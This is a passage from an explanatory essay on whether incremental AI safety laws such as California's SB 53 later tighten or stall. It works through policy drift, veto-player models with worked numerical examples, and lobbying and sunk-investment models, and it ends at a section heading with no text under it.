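# Does gradual AI safety regulation tighten over time or stall under interest-group opposition?

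## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety laws often begin with modest duties. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. It does not require an outside auditor to check the plan, and it does not let the state block the release of a model that looks dangerous. Lawmakers who want to add either measure must pass another law.

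Suppose a second state copies the Californian law. Five years later, its legislature may require independent audits and limit what developers can release. Or it may still require only that developers publish a plan, even though their models can do far more than the ones lawmakers had in mind. Both outcomes are plausible, and the dispute is over whether passing the modest law makes the stricter one more or less likely.

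Whether a modest law makes strict regulation more likely depends on the alternative. If there is no stricter bill to support, the alternative is no law at all. The choice is harder when advocates could win a stricter bill by holding out, because the modest law may be better than nothing but worse than waiting. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong that favours an international ban on superintelligent AI, argues that neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act was competing with a stronger bill, so advocates of strict rules could endorse both while giving up little.

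### Terms

*Incremental regulation* means passing a first law with modest duties in the hope or expectation that stricter laws will follow. California's SB 53 fits this definition. In its opening findings, lawmakers wrote that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time" (archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

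*Tightening* is a later change that adds duties, widens coverage or strengthens enforcement. In September 2026, California tightened its law on companion chatbots, which are AI systems that people talk to for company. Operators that admit children must now assess risks before release and offer parental controls, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*.

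Regulation *stalls* when a rule stays the same even though the risk, the technology or the evidence has changed. For example, a state's regulation has stalled if it still requires only plans after five years of AI progress.

*Reversal* is a change that repeals, narrows or postpones a duty already in law. For example, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026 with a law based on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, complained that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

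A *commitment to tightening* is a provision that makes stricter rules arrive unless someone acts to stop them, such as a clause that makes audits compulsory from a fixed date. An instruction to review the law is weaker. SB 53 tells California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and companies it covers, but the legislature can ignore the advice. A draft federal bill of June 2026 would loosen by default, because its safety plans and six-monthly audits would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

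An *organised interest* is a firm, trade association, union or campaign group that acts to influence policy. AI developers are organised interests, and so is EPIC. According to *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025), such a group's influence on politicians depends on how many votes lie within the industry and its suppliers, where those votes are located, given the electoral rules, how sympathetic the public finds its message, and how much money it has. Market size and political power are therefore related but separate. A very profitable industry with few employees and a bad reputation may have less political power than its share price suggests.

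*Sunk investment* is money a firm has already spent and cannot recover if the rules change, such as the cost of training a model that a later rule bars from release.

*Salience* is how much attention voters pay to an issue when they judge politicians. Callander argues that a politician can safely ignore voters whose choice does not depend on the issue, which leaves organised interests to shape policy. AI may be becoming more salient in the United States. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from the midterm elections in which more than half of voters reported that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. The figure combines the two subjects, so it counts a voter who objects to a data center near her home the same as one who fears losing control of advanced AI.

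### Stringency relative to the technology

The text of a law is a poor guide to whether the law has become stricter when the thing it governs keeps changing. Congress has not indexed the US minimum wage to inflation, so the wage loses value as prices rise unless Congress passes a new law. Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015), in *Drift and conversion*, use this example to explain what political scientists call *drift*, in which a policy stays in place while changes around it alter its effects. Someone who wants a lower real minimum wage only has to prevent the update. Drift can also happen without deliberate obstruction, because lawmakers may lack a large enough coalition or have other priorities (Galvin and Hacker, 2020, *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*).

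In AI safety, the capability of models plays the part that prices play for the minimum wage. A little notation makes the comparison exact. Let *N* be the protection that the most capable models call for, and *S* the protection that the law delivers. The gap that matters is

*G = N − S*.

If capability grows and *N* rises with it while *S* stays the same, *G* widens, and the law has in effect loosened without anyone voting to loosen it. A legislature can also add duties, which raises *S*, and still fall behind because *N* rose faster. That still counts as tightening, which is defined above as a change in the law, whether or not the change keeps pace with *N*.

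Although *N* and *S* can't be measured directly, a law's parts can be checked one by one. SB 53 applies to models that developers train with more than 10^26 computing operations. If developers learn to reach a dangerous capability with less computing, models with that capability fall below the threshold and the law no longer covers them. The duty to publish a plan can also become less adequate as models improve. A plan may protect well enough against a model that gives a novice slight help with a biological weapon but be badly inadequate against one that gives a lot. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold above which the law's fullest duties apply, and 0.002% for a company with revenue of $50 billion.

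Drift can also make a law stricter. The $500 million threshold does not rise with inflation, and computing tends to get cheaper, so more companies and models may cross the two thresholds each year without any vote. Galvin and Hacker found that drift in American social policy expanded welfare and disability insurance but shrank the protection people got from labour law and health care. Determining whether a law with unchanged text has become stricter or weaker therefore requires looking at coverage, duties and penalties separately.

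In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) urged lawmakers to provide ways to adapt thresholds over time, and to replace computing power as the measure if it stops tracking what matters. Evidence about AI risks can change quickly. They judged that between the March 2025 draft and the final version in June, evidence had grown that AI models add to the risk of weapons of mass destruction and of losing control of AI systems.

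The size of *N* is a matter of judgement, and people who think catastrophe is remote will see an unchanged law as adequate, or as excessive from the start. They may also treat the tendency of rules to become outdated as a reason not to write them, rather than a reason to update them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls this tendency the "pacing problem" and finds it in both state and federal action.

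### Survival, tightening and enforcement

A law can survive for decades without tightening, and it can tighten on paper while nobody enforces it. Evidence about a law's survival, tightening or enforcement is therefore often weak evidence about the other two.

A law survives if it stays on the books in something like its original form. Survival is not guaranteed. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) recounts that the European Commission announced in autumn 2025 that it meant to revise the European Union's AI Act, which had not yet fully come into force. Even a law that survives may never become stricter, so a study that records only repeal dates cannot settle whether laws tighten.

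Enforcement is what officials do with the powers they have. SB 53 lets California's Attorney General sue developers, and how often that happens will depend on staff, evidence and political will. Bringing more cases under the present law would be enforcement, whereas a later law that raised the penalties would count as tightening. Enforcement can also drift, as in Galvin and Hacker's example of regulators whose inspectors fail to keep up with the growth or movement of the activity they inspect. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape*, another LessWrong essay, adds the political difficulty that finding out whether a regulation works also requires measuring whether the regulators are doing their jobs.

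Some laws are hard to classify. In September 2026 California created a register of AI auditors and a voluntary state credentialing scheme for them, but it still does not require any developer to obtain an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Developers' duties have not grown, but the state is now arranging to have the qualified auditors that compulsory audits would need. Whether that counts as progress depends on which of two expectations one has about first steps.

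### Two expectations

Optimists expect the first regulation to create the conditions for the next. A duty to report incidents, for example, requires the state to set up an office to receive the reports. The office's staff learn how the industry works, and legislators can draw on the reports instead of relying on speculation. Auditors, researchers and others whose work depends on the law come to support it. California's SB 53 takes a first step toward this process by requiring the Office of Emergency Services to send the legislature a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, starting in January 2027.

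Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2018) hold a careful version of this view in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency*. They propose that governments choose early climate measures that can remove the barriers to stricter ones, which they call policy sequencing. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has expressed a similar hope. His earlier and stronger bill, SB 1047, included third-party audits, and Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 left the audits out, but in February 2026 Wiener predicted that they could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

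The pessimistic expectation is that the first step relieves the pressure for further action. Legislators who have passed an AI safety law can tell voters they have dealt with the matter, and opponents of the next bill can say that rules already exist. The LessWrong essay on weak regulations lists this danger as "regulation fatigue". Under this view, the industry also grows in the meantime, and its firms organise their compliance around the existing rule, which gives them a reason to defend it against anything stricter.

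The AI Now Institute, a research group that wants binding limits on AI companies, argues in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* that a federal law requiring basic disclosures and barring states from going further would be as harmful as no regulation. Lawyers call this displacement of state laws by a national law on the same subject *preemption*. Callander argues that policymakers are in a race to learn which rules AI needs before the industry grows strong enough to block them.

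Both arguments leave room for some first steps. Callander worries about delay, and one of his remedies is to create a dedicated AI agency early, which is itself a first step. AI Now's warning is based largely on preemption. A federal law that set a minimum and let stricter state laws stand would avoid much of that complaint, though it might still cause fatigue. The pessimists' case is therefore much stronger against a first law that closes off other routes to a stricter one than against a first law that merely requires little.

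The two expectations are also compatible. One law can both train inspectors and make voters complacent, and the outcome then depends on which effect is larger. The first law may also have no effect on later regulation. The LessWrong essay raises the possibility that a change in public attitudes could produce a weak law and later a strong one, without the first causing the second.

Stalls do not necessarily last, either. Galvin and Hacker argue that as a policy drifts, problems mount and new groups form to demand a remedy, although the old policy still limits which remedies they can get. Of their four American cases, health care and welfare eventually saw major legislation, while labour law and disability insurance did not. This process is slow, which may matter more for AI than for any of the four. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*,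 reported that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, objected at a December 2026 panel to a proposal to stop states from regulating AI development for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. If he is right, a law that tightens after twenty years may prove the optimists right but still come too late.

### What each kind of evidence can show

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a formal model in which a general-purpose AI developer and a second firm both invest in a technology and share its profits. With no regulation, the technology reaches a safety level of one half on the model's scale. For a range of profit-sharing terms, a minimum standard set below one half leads the general-purpose developer to cut its safety investment until the technology only just complies. This makes the technology less safe than it would be with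 no rule. In other cases, regulation holds the firms to a bargain that they could not otherwise trust each other to keep, which makes the firms better off and the technology safer. A weak rule can therefore backfire under certain conditions, but how often those conditions hold is an empirical question. The model covers how firms respond to a given standard, not whether lawmakers would later raise it.

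Statistical studies can show what happens on average across many laws, but the common cause just mentioned can distort their results. Public opinion may already have been moving towards strict laws in the places that pass a modest one, and a simple correlation would then attribute to the first law what was really the effect of public opinion. Evidence from psychology can't easily fill this gap. The most rigorous research found for the LessWrong essay was a 1983 review of studies of the "foot-in-the-door" effect, in which someone who has granted a small request becomes readier to grant a large one. The findings were mixed, and a person asked for a favour is only loosely analogous to a legislature under lobbying.

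Case histories are better at showing mechanisms. Bommasani and colleagues used newspapers and government documents from the time to look for moments when regulation could have changed the outcome. In the history of tobacco, they found that weaker federal rules preempted states' efforts to respond to the harm, which is the sequence AI Now fears. Such a case shows that the mechanism exists but not how common it is. The political scientists Galvin and Hacker chose four policies that had all drifted, so their cases have the same limit.

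The record of AI law is short, but it offers direct evidence that doesn't depend on an analogy with another industry. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and a month later Wiener himself thought it too soon to judge. In the same year, California tightened its chatbot law and Colorado reversed course. The California change protects children who talk to chatbots, who are more sympathetic victims than catastrophic risk has yet produced, so it is an uncertain guide to what will happen to the safety plans.

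## Veto-player models: how a first step changes what can pass next

A stricter AI safety law can pass only if everyone who could block it prefers it to the rules already in force. A modest first law replaces those rules, so it changes what each blocker gets by refusing the next bill. The simplest models of this effect support the view that regulation will stall, because a legislator who finds the modest law acceptable has less reason to accept a strict one. But those models assume fixed preferences, and the result can reverse if preferences change.

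### Veto players and the win set

In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), the political scientist George Tsebelis defined a *veto player* as a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. The status quo is the rule that stays in force if lawmakers agree on nothing new. The *win set* of the status quo contains every policy that all veto players prefer to it. If the win set is empty, nothing can change, and if it is small, only small changes can pass.

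A constitution creates some veto players, such as the US president, House and Senate. Others are political parties whose votes a coalition government needs. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) treats both kinds alike, which lets him compare countries with very different institutions. He argues that change gets harder when there are more veto players, when their preferences are further apart, and when each is more united internally.

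Adding a veto player can never enlarge the win set, because the newcomer can only rule policies out. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) illustrates the reverse case, removing vetoes, with the European Community. Until 1987 its governments decided by unanimity in practice, so each one was a veto player. The Single European Act then introduced qualified majority voting, which requires more than a simple majority but not unanimity. Hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the single market was complete within five years.

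Distance matters because a new veto player whose views lie between those of the existing ones blocks no additional changes. Any change that suits the players on either side of her also suits her. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". A president who agrees with the majority in parliament therefore adds no obstacle, while one from a hostile party may add a large one.

The effect of cohesion is less intuitive. When members of a simple-majority chamber disagree about several issues at once, many different majorities are possible, so a proposer who fails to win over one group can try to assemble another. If the members all think alike, the proposer has only one group to persuade.

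In these models, institutions that make a weak law hard to strengthen also make it hard to repeal, so people who mainly fear repeal may welcome obstacles that frustrate those who want stricter rules.

The win set contains the policies that could pass. Which one passes depends on the agenda-setter, who in these models makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to the others. She picks her favourite policy from the win set, so she has a lot of influence when the set is large and none when it is empty.

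### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that stringency runs from 0 (no rules) to 10. A reformer who sets the agenda wants 9, and the only veto player, a governor, wants 4. Each prefers whichever policy is closer to what they want.

With no law in place, policy is 4 points below the governor's ideal. She will therefore accept any law up to 8, which is 4 points above it. At exactly 8 she is indifferent, and we assume she signs. The reformer proposes 8, and it becomes law.

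Now suppose the state already has a modest law at 3. That is only 1 point from the governor's ideal, so she will accept at most 5. If the first law is at 4, she already has what she wants and will accept nothing stricter.

In general, if the governor wants *v* and the present law is *s*, with *s* below *v*, the strictest law she will accept is

*C = 2v − s*.

*Dynamics of Policymaking* (Buisseret and Bernhardt 2017) uses this formula, which builds on Romer and Rosenthal's 1979 agenda-setting model. The formula implies that each point of stringency in the first law lowers the maximum stringency of the second by one point.

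A reformer who could get 8 at once would never ask for 3, so the small first step needs an explanation. Perhaps an earlier governor wanted only 1.5 and would have vetoed anything above 3. Perhaps the governor's allies wrote the first bill and set it at 4, her preferred level. In both cases, someone else's preferences shaped the status quo, which still limits the reformer after that person has gone.

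The ceiling also assumes that the governor cares about nothing else in the bill. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, notes that the theory rules out side payments, and that even many veto players could easily agree on change if they cared about different things. A governor who wants no AI law stricter than 4 might sign one at 6 if it came with something she values more, such as money for the state's universities. The first law still matters, because the reformer now has to offer something in return for a concession that the governor would once have made for nothing.

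### When preferences move

Suppose an accident persuades the governor that AI needs stricter rules, and she now wants 6. With no law in place, she would accept anything on the scale, so the reformer gets 9. With a law at 3, she would accept nothing above 9, so the reformer still gets 9 and is no worse off for having passed the modest law first.

The answer is different if the change of mind is smaller. The table shows the strictest law the reformer can obtain, given that she never asks for more than 9.

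| What the governor wants | No law yet | First law at 3 | First law at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| 6 | 9 | 9 | 8 |

If the governor moves only to 5, a reformer who starts from no law can pass a law at 9, while one who starts from a law at 3 can pass a law at 7. Even if the governor moves to 6, a reformer who starts from a law at 4 ends up one point lower than one who starts from no law. An accident therefore helps the reformer from every starting point, but it removes the disadvantage of the first step only if it shifts opinion far enough. Accidents have shifted opinion in other regulated industries, as later sections describe.

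The accident in this example would have happened with or without the first law. Optimists make the stronger claim that the first law itself changes what veto players want. By the formula, moving the law up lowers the ceiling by the same amount, while moving the governor's ideal up raises the ceiling by twice the distance she moves. So the first step raises the ceiling only if it shifts the governor up by more than half the size of the step. A law at 3 would have to move her from 4 to beyond 5.5. Incident reports that reveal serious dangers might do that, but filings that nobody reads would not.

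Regulation fatigue would move preferences the other way. If it leaves the governor wanting only 3, a law at 3 is as strict as she will go. Buisseret and Bernhardt cite Gupta's study of social movements, which found that steady gains can make an issue seem less urgent and weaken the activism behind it. They also give the example of Margaret Thatcher's government letting British tenants buy their state-owned homes, which may have changed the new owners' interests more directly, and with them their views on redistribution.

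Drift can also change what the governor will accept. If the scale measures protection relative to what current models call for, a law that began at 3 may slip to 1. A governor who still wants 4 would then accept up to 7. As the first law goes out of date, it therefore limits the next one less, provided that the governor notices, but people are exposed to the risk in the meantime.

### Holding out or taking what is on offer

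A reformer who understands this might refuse the modest law and wait for a friendlier governor. Buisseret and Bernhardt analyse when that is wise. Their model has two terms separated by an election. In each term, a proposer makes an offer and a veto player accepts or rejects it. The first term's outcome becomes the status quo in the second. The election may replace either player. The proposer is a radical, who wants far-reaching reform, or a reactionary, who wants to move policy the other way. The veto player is a centrist at first and may later be a progressive or a conservative. Proposers hold more extreme views than any veto player.

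The choice depends on whether the next proposer and the next veto player will be able to agree on a change. Buisseret and Bernhardt call two players *aligned* if there is some policy that both prefer to the status quo.

A radical who expects to face a progressive veto player after the election has a reason to wait. The progressive will accept a large reform because he is dissatisfied with the present rules, and a modest law now would make him less dissatisfied. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the present governor will accept at most 3 and her possible successor wants 4. If the radical takes 3 now, she can reach only 5 under the successor, instead of the 8 she could reach by waiting.

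Buisseret and Bernhardt measure a politician's loss as the square of the distance between the policy and her ideal. By that measure, waiting costs the reformer 45 units in the first term, because she lives with 0 instead of 3. It saves her 15 units in the second, because she ends at 8 instead of 5. Even if she is certain that the successor will arrive, she should wait only if the second term matters to her more than three times as much as the first. If it matters nine times as much, she should wait when the successor's chance of taking office is better than one in three. (If the present governor stays on, the reformer can still collect the 3 in the second term.)

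A weight of nine is plausible if the second law will stay in force for decades. It is much less plausible for someone who expects dangerous AI systems within a few years, because much of the risk the law is meant to reduce would then fall in the first term.

A radical may also hold back because she fears losing power. Suppose 0 means no AI rules and higher numbers mean stricter ones, and the next proposer wants 0 but faces a governor who wants 2. The governor would reject any change to a law at 2, but she would accept a cut from 3 to 1 or from 4 to 0, so a stricter first law can end up weaker. In the full model, this reactionary proposer can push policy back past its starting point. An opponent has less room to do that in a state that starts with no AI rules, although preemption or a shield against lawsuits would have a similar effect.

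The advice is the opposite if the next proposer and veto player are likely to disagree about the direction of change. Neither will be able to change the law, so whatever passes now will last, and the radical should take as much as she can get. She gains nothing by leaving the veto player dissatisfied with the law, because she will have no chance to use that dissatisfaction to pass a larger change later.

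The same reasoning explains why waiting for a friendlier veto player can be a mistake. When a progressive veto player becomes more likely and a conservative one less likely, a radical holds back more only if she is confident enough of keeping the power to propose. The probability of keeping it must exceed one half plus a term that depends on how extreme the veto players are relative to the proposers. Under the model's assumptions, this threshold lies between 50% and 75%. Below the threshold, she pushes for more reform immediately because the greater danger, a harsh reversal, has receded.

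Opponents of reform can make the same calculation. If radicals are likely to control both proposals and vetoes after the election, and the future matters enough, a reactionary proposes *more* reform than a radical would, to reduce the demand for further change. Buisseret and Bernhardt's examples include the Life Peerages Act of 1958, in which a Conservative British government modernised the House of Lords over bitter Labour opposition. A Conservative MP later argued that such reforms had protected the Lords from people who wanted to abolish it. By this logic, an AI developer that expects strict rules may sincerely support a mild law as a way to prevent a strict one.

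Some campaigners reason this way. In 2009 a coalition called TheClean.org opposed an American bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions, partly because it feared the public would think the bill had solved the problem. Buisseret and Bernhardt chose such examples to illustrate their model, so they show that the motive exists but not how often holding out succeeds.

The basic model also assumes that the veto player judges each bill by its immediate effect. A far-sighted veto player who expects radical reformers to win the next election may accept a law stricter than the model's ceiling, because it would settle the matter before they take office. She may also reject bills that a short-sighted veto player would sign. The worked example is therefore least reliable when all the players are thinking several moves ahead.

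### Lobbying without a veto

Neither AI developers nor campaign groups can veto a bill, so a theory limited to actors with formal veto power might seem to leave out the organised interests that matter most to AI regulation.

The usual reply is that such groups work through the people who do hold vetoes. Ganghof describes research on health care and the welfare state that treats each veto point as an opportunity for interest groups to block change. In the worked example, if there is no law yet, a lobby that persuades the governor to want 3 instead of 4 lowers the strictest law the governor will accept from 8 to 6. If the first law is already at 3, the same persuasion leads the governor to veto any tightening. The lobby needs to win over only one veto player, while reformers need the agreement of all of them. Callander's warning about a growing industry also fits the model, as a prediction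 that the veto player will come to prefer weaker regulation while reformers wait.

This reply accounts for where lobbying happens but not for how strong it is. The model takes the governor's ideal policy as given, so it can't show how much money or how many jobs it takes to move her from 4 to 3, or whether the first law changes those amounts.

Politicians may also block a bill for reasons unrelated to its content. An opposition party may refuse to help pass a popular law that it prefers to the status quo, because voters would credit the government. Ganghof models this with a *sacrifice ratio*, which is the greatest distance from her ideal that a veto player will accept in a new policy, divided by the distance from her ideal to the status quo. In the worked example the ratio is 1. If it were 0.6, a governor who wants 4 would accept at most 6.4 when there is no law and 4.6 when the law is at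 3. The lower ratio makes tightening harder from both starting points, but the first law then reduces the maximum she would accept by 1.8 points instead of 3. A party that wants to keep its place in a coalition may have a ratio above 1 and accept a law it likes slightly less than the status quo.

### Beliefs, and who counts as a veto player

Ganghof's more basic criticism is of the assumption that preferences are fixed. He distinguishes the outcomes politicians want, such as economic growth, from the policies they support to achieve them, such as a particular tax rate. A shock can change people's beliefs about which policies work without changing their goals.

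Ganghof's main example is the American tax reform of 1986, which put pressure on other rich countries to cut their rates. Hallerberg and Basinger found that countries with more than one veto player cut less. Yet the Labour governments of Australia and New Zealand, which did not generally favour tax cuts for the rich, made cuts comparable to Thatcher's. Ganghof infers that the American reform changed finance ministers' beliefs so much that ideology stopped mattering. He argues that if beliefs converged across countries, they probably also converged among the veto players within each country, in which case the number of veto players would explain little. Australia, for example, made large cuts even though its Senate was an additional veto player.

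A governor's preferred stringency on AI safety therefore depends partly on how dangerous she believes AI is. Two governors who care equally about preventing disasters may prefer stringency levels of 2 and 8 because they disagree about what AI models can do. Evidence can change such preferences, but it can't settle a conflict that is only about money. This makes the optimists' case more plausible for veto players who are unsure about the risk than for those whose state depends on the industry's taxes.

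Veto-player explanations can also be circular. Nobody can observe what a legislator wants, so researchers often infer it from her votes and then use it to explain those votes. Ganghof notes that a researcher who is flexible enough can nearly always construct a veto-player explanation. If a state's AI law stalls, the researcher can say that the governor was satisfied, and if it tightens, that the governor's preferences had changed. Such an explanation is informative only if there is evidence of those preferences from before the vote.

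Researchers also disagree about which actors count as veto players. Tsebelis leaves out opposition parties even when the government lacks a majority in parliament, while other scholars regard them as powerful checks. He expects courts to matter little when the other veto players appoint judges who share their views, but Ganghof found that Germany's constitutional court was crucial in tax policy. Indices include from two to ten types of veto player and rank countries differently. Tsebelis's own test of the theory, on European labour laws, depends heavily on four unusual governments.

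Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein (2010), in *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs*, question whether more veto players make policy harder to adapt. In their cross-country data, they found no negative correlation between the number of veto players and policy adaptability. They suggest that having more veto positions gives each politician a better chance of holding one again, and that politicians who expect to keep meeting may cooperate and have less reason to write rigid policies that bind everyone. Their model, however, concerns shocks that make adjustment beneficial for all the players. A stricter AI law may fit that description after a disaster that frightens everyone, but it fits poorly while developers and their political allies expect to lose from it.

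### Congress, a state and the European Union

A rough count of veto players still helps show where a modest first law is most likely to stall. A federal AI law needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. The Senate filibuster makes passage harder, because ending debate on most important bills takes 60 of the 100 votes. Tsebelis observes that this usually gives the minority party a say even when one party controls all three institutions.

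The 60-vote rule also reverses the effect of cohesion. Suppose the median senator wants an AI law at 4, but the senator who casts the sixtieth vote for a stricter law wants 2. With no law in place, the Senate will accept at most 4, and once a law stands at 2, it will accept nothing stricter. If senators agreed more closely, the sixtieth vote would lie nearer to 4 and more could pass. Loosening the law would also need 60 votes. If the senator who casts the sixtieth vote for a weaker law wants 6, the Senate can neither tighten nor loosen any law between 2 and 6. Following Buisseret and Bernhardt's advice for gridlock, reformers should get as much as they can into the first federal law, because they may wait a long time for a second.

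In most states, the veto players are the two legislative chambers and the governor. An ordinary bill in California needs only a simple majority in each chamber, which makes both tightening and reversal easier than in Congress. But single-party control does not turn the chambers and the governor into one veto player. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 although his own party had passed it. Tsebelis makes the same point about the federal government, where loose party discipline leaves the president a separate veto player even under unified government.

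Wiener's prediction that audits could return under the next governor relies on a change of veto player. The strictest law that any given successor would accept is weaker with SB 53 in place than it would be without it, unless what the state learns from SB 53 shifts that successor's preferences far enough toward stricter rules. California also lets citizens put laws on the ballot by petition. In a referendum, Tsebelis notes, whoever writes the question needs only the voters' approval, so a group that can afford to collect the signatures can bypass the legislature and the governor.

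In the European Union, the Commission proposes most laws, and both the Council of national governments and the European Parliament must agree to them. The Council usually needs the support of 55% of member states, representing 65% of the population. Parliament must pass some amendments by a majority of all its members, which is three-quarters of those present if a third are absent. Tightening the AI Act therefore requires a Commission proposal and large majorities in both the Council and Parliament.

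Obstacles to legislation may shift power away from legislators. According to a review published by the Independent Institute, a think tank, Tsebelis predicted in his book that the EU's rules after the Nice Treaty of 2001 would make policy more stable and leave more power with officials and courts. He reasons that judges and officials can interpret a law more freely when legislators would struggle to agree on overruling them. Guidance and court rulings might then make an AI law stricter or weaker while its text stays the same.

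These counts are all based on current requirements staying in place unless the veto players agree to change them. If a law schedules stricter duties for set dates, those duties take effect by default, and opponents need every veto player's consent to stop them.

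## Models of lobbying and sunk investment

Veto-player models do not cover how much developers would spend to change a governor's mind, or whether a modest first law raises or lowers that amount. Several economic models do, and most of them depend on sunk investment.

### Why a few firms organise more easily than many citizens

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) asked when people who share an interest will find it worthwhile to contribute to a joint effort to pursue it. He concluded that small groups usually manage this better than large ones.

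Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict AI rule would cost each of five developers $100 million and be worth $20 to each of 50 million people. The public would gain $1 billion and the developers would lose $500 million, so the rule is worth having. If a campaign to defeat it costs $10 million, any one developer would come out ahead by paying for the whole campaign. No citizen would pay for a rival campaign. Even if asked for only $5, she would know that it could not affect the outcome and that she would get the rule's benefits whether or not she gave. Economists call this *free riding*.

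Free riding persists even when people have more at stake. Someone who believes that advanced AI might kill her has far more than $20 at risk, but her donation still makes no noticeable difference. Large groups can overcome free riding by offering members benefits that outsiders don't get, such as insurance or a magazine. A rich donor who cares enough about the issue can also pay for a campaign alone, just as a developer can.

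Firms free ride too. Each of the five developers would prefer the other four to pay for the campaign, and the one with the most to lose may end up paying for the whole campaign.

Olson's argument explains why developers start with an advantage over the public, but they have that advantage both before and after a first law passes, so the argument does not show that the first law makes any difference.

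### Investing in a policy and then paying to keep it

*Policy Persistence* (Coate and Morris, 1995) starts from a gap in the usual explanation that policies outlive their purpose because the people who benefit organise to defend them. A group strong enough to defend a policy would presumably have been strong enough to win it in the first place, so the policy would exist today whether or not an earlier government had introduced it. The same objection applies to pessimism about modest AI laws. If developers can block a strict law after a modest one has passed, it isn't obvious why they couldn't have blocked it before.

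Coate and Morris argue that firms respond to a policy by investing, which makes the policy worth more to them. Their model has one firm, a policymaker and the public, and runs for two periods. The firm can operate in sector A or sector B and pays a cost *s* each time it moves. Sector A is more profitable unless a policy such as a subsidy makes B more profitable. In the first period, the policy is either in place or not, and the firm chooses a sector. At the start of the second period, the firm offers the policymaker a payment for enacting the policy, the policymaker decides whether to enact it, and the firm chooses a sector again.

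The firm's profit is *a* in A and, with the policy, *b* in B. If the firm begins the second period in A, it would pay at most *b − a − s* for the policy, because it would have to spend *s* on moving to B to benefit. If it begins in B, it would pay at most *b − a + s*, because it would have to spend *s* on moving back if the policy ended. Having invested therefore raises its willingness to pay by *2s*.

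This can decide the outcome. Suppose the firm earns 10 in A, 14 in B with the policy and 7 in B without it. Moving costs 2, and the policy costs the public 10 when the firm is in B. The policymaker cares about society's total wealth and his own income, and will give up one unit of society's wealth to gain one unit of income.

| Where the firm begins period two | Most it would pay | Least the policymaker would accept | Outcome |
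|---|---|---|---|
| Sector A | 2 | 8 | No policy |
| Sector B | 6 | 4 | Policy continues |

The policymaker accepts a smaller payment when the firm is already in B because society no longer bears the cost of moving it there. The firm foresees this. If the policy exists in period one, a firm in A moves to B and earns 22 over the two periods, net of the 4 it pays the policymaker, instead of the 20 it would earn by staying. If the policy doesn't exist in period one, the firm stays in A. The policy is therefore in force in the second period only if it was in force in the first.

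This result depends on several assumptions. Coate and Morris write that their theory "critically depends" on the firm being the only lobbyist. If citizens could make offers too, they would outbid the firm for any policy that cost them more than the firm gained. The policymaker must also be moderately self-interested. For the example above to hold whichever sector the firm starts in, the most social wealth he would give up for a unit of his own must be between about two-thirds and four-thirds of a unit. A more public-spirited policymaker would drop the policy in period two whatever had happened earlier, and a sufficiently self-interested one would always enact it. Coate and Morris also assume that voters cannot respond to a bad policy by electing someone harder to influence, which is doubtful if AI is becoming a major election issue.

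With more than one firm, the outcome is less certain. Suppose two firms would each pay up to 3 for a policy whose price is 4. If each expects the other to offer nothing, neither will pay the full price alone, so both may offer nothing even though together they value the policy at 6. If each expects the other to offer 2, they get it. Coate and Morris show in an appendix that both outcomes are stable and that the policy does not persist in the one where the firms fail to pay. A trade association that collects from all its members would remove this obstacle. A merger would too, since a single firm with a stake of 6 would pay the 4.

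Coate and Morris's model also doesn't fit AI safety law exactly, because the policy they study is a favour to industry, while a safety rule is mostly a burden. The nearest equivalent of their favour is leniency, and the nearest equivalent of sector B is a business that is profitable only while the rules stay lenient, such as selling frequent releases of models that no outsider has tested. But developers can build that business without any law. A modest law therefore entrenches it only compared with a strict law passed early, unless the modest law also gives developers something they lacked before, such as a shield against lawsuits or state regulation.

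The same mechanism can help reformers. Coate and Morris consider an outside lender that offers a country a loan on condition that it drops a wasteful policy for one period. The firm leaves sector B and, when the condition ends, will no longer pay enough to bring the policy back. A strict AI rule that lasted only a few years might have lasting effects if developers left businesses that it made unprofitable. Legislators who expect temporary measures to become permanent may also refuse useful ones, such as a short exemption for small developers.

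The model implies that policies should last longer where firms have sunk more money into them, and that the first policy has no effect on the second when moving is free. Coate and Morris also mention explanations of persistence that do not need sunk investment. People may fight harder to keep an entitlement than they would have fought to gain it, and beneficiaries can learn from a policy who the other beneficiaries are, which makes it easier for them to organise. If either explanation is right, a modest law could gain defenders even if complying with it cost almost nothing.

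### Refusing to invest so that the rule fails

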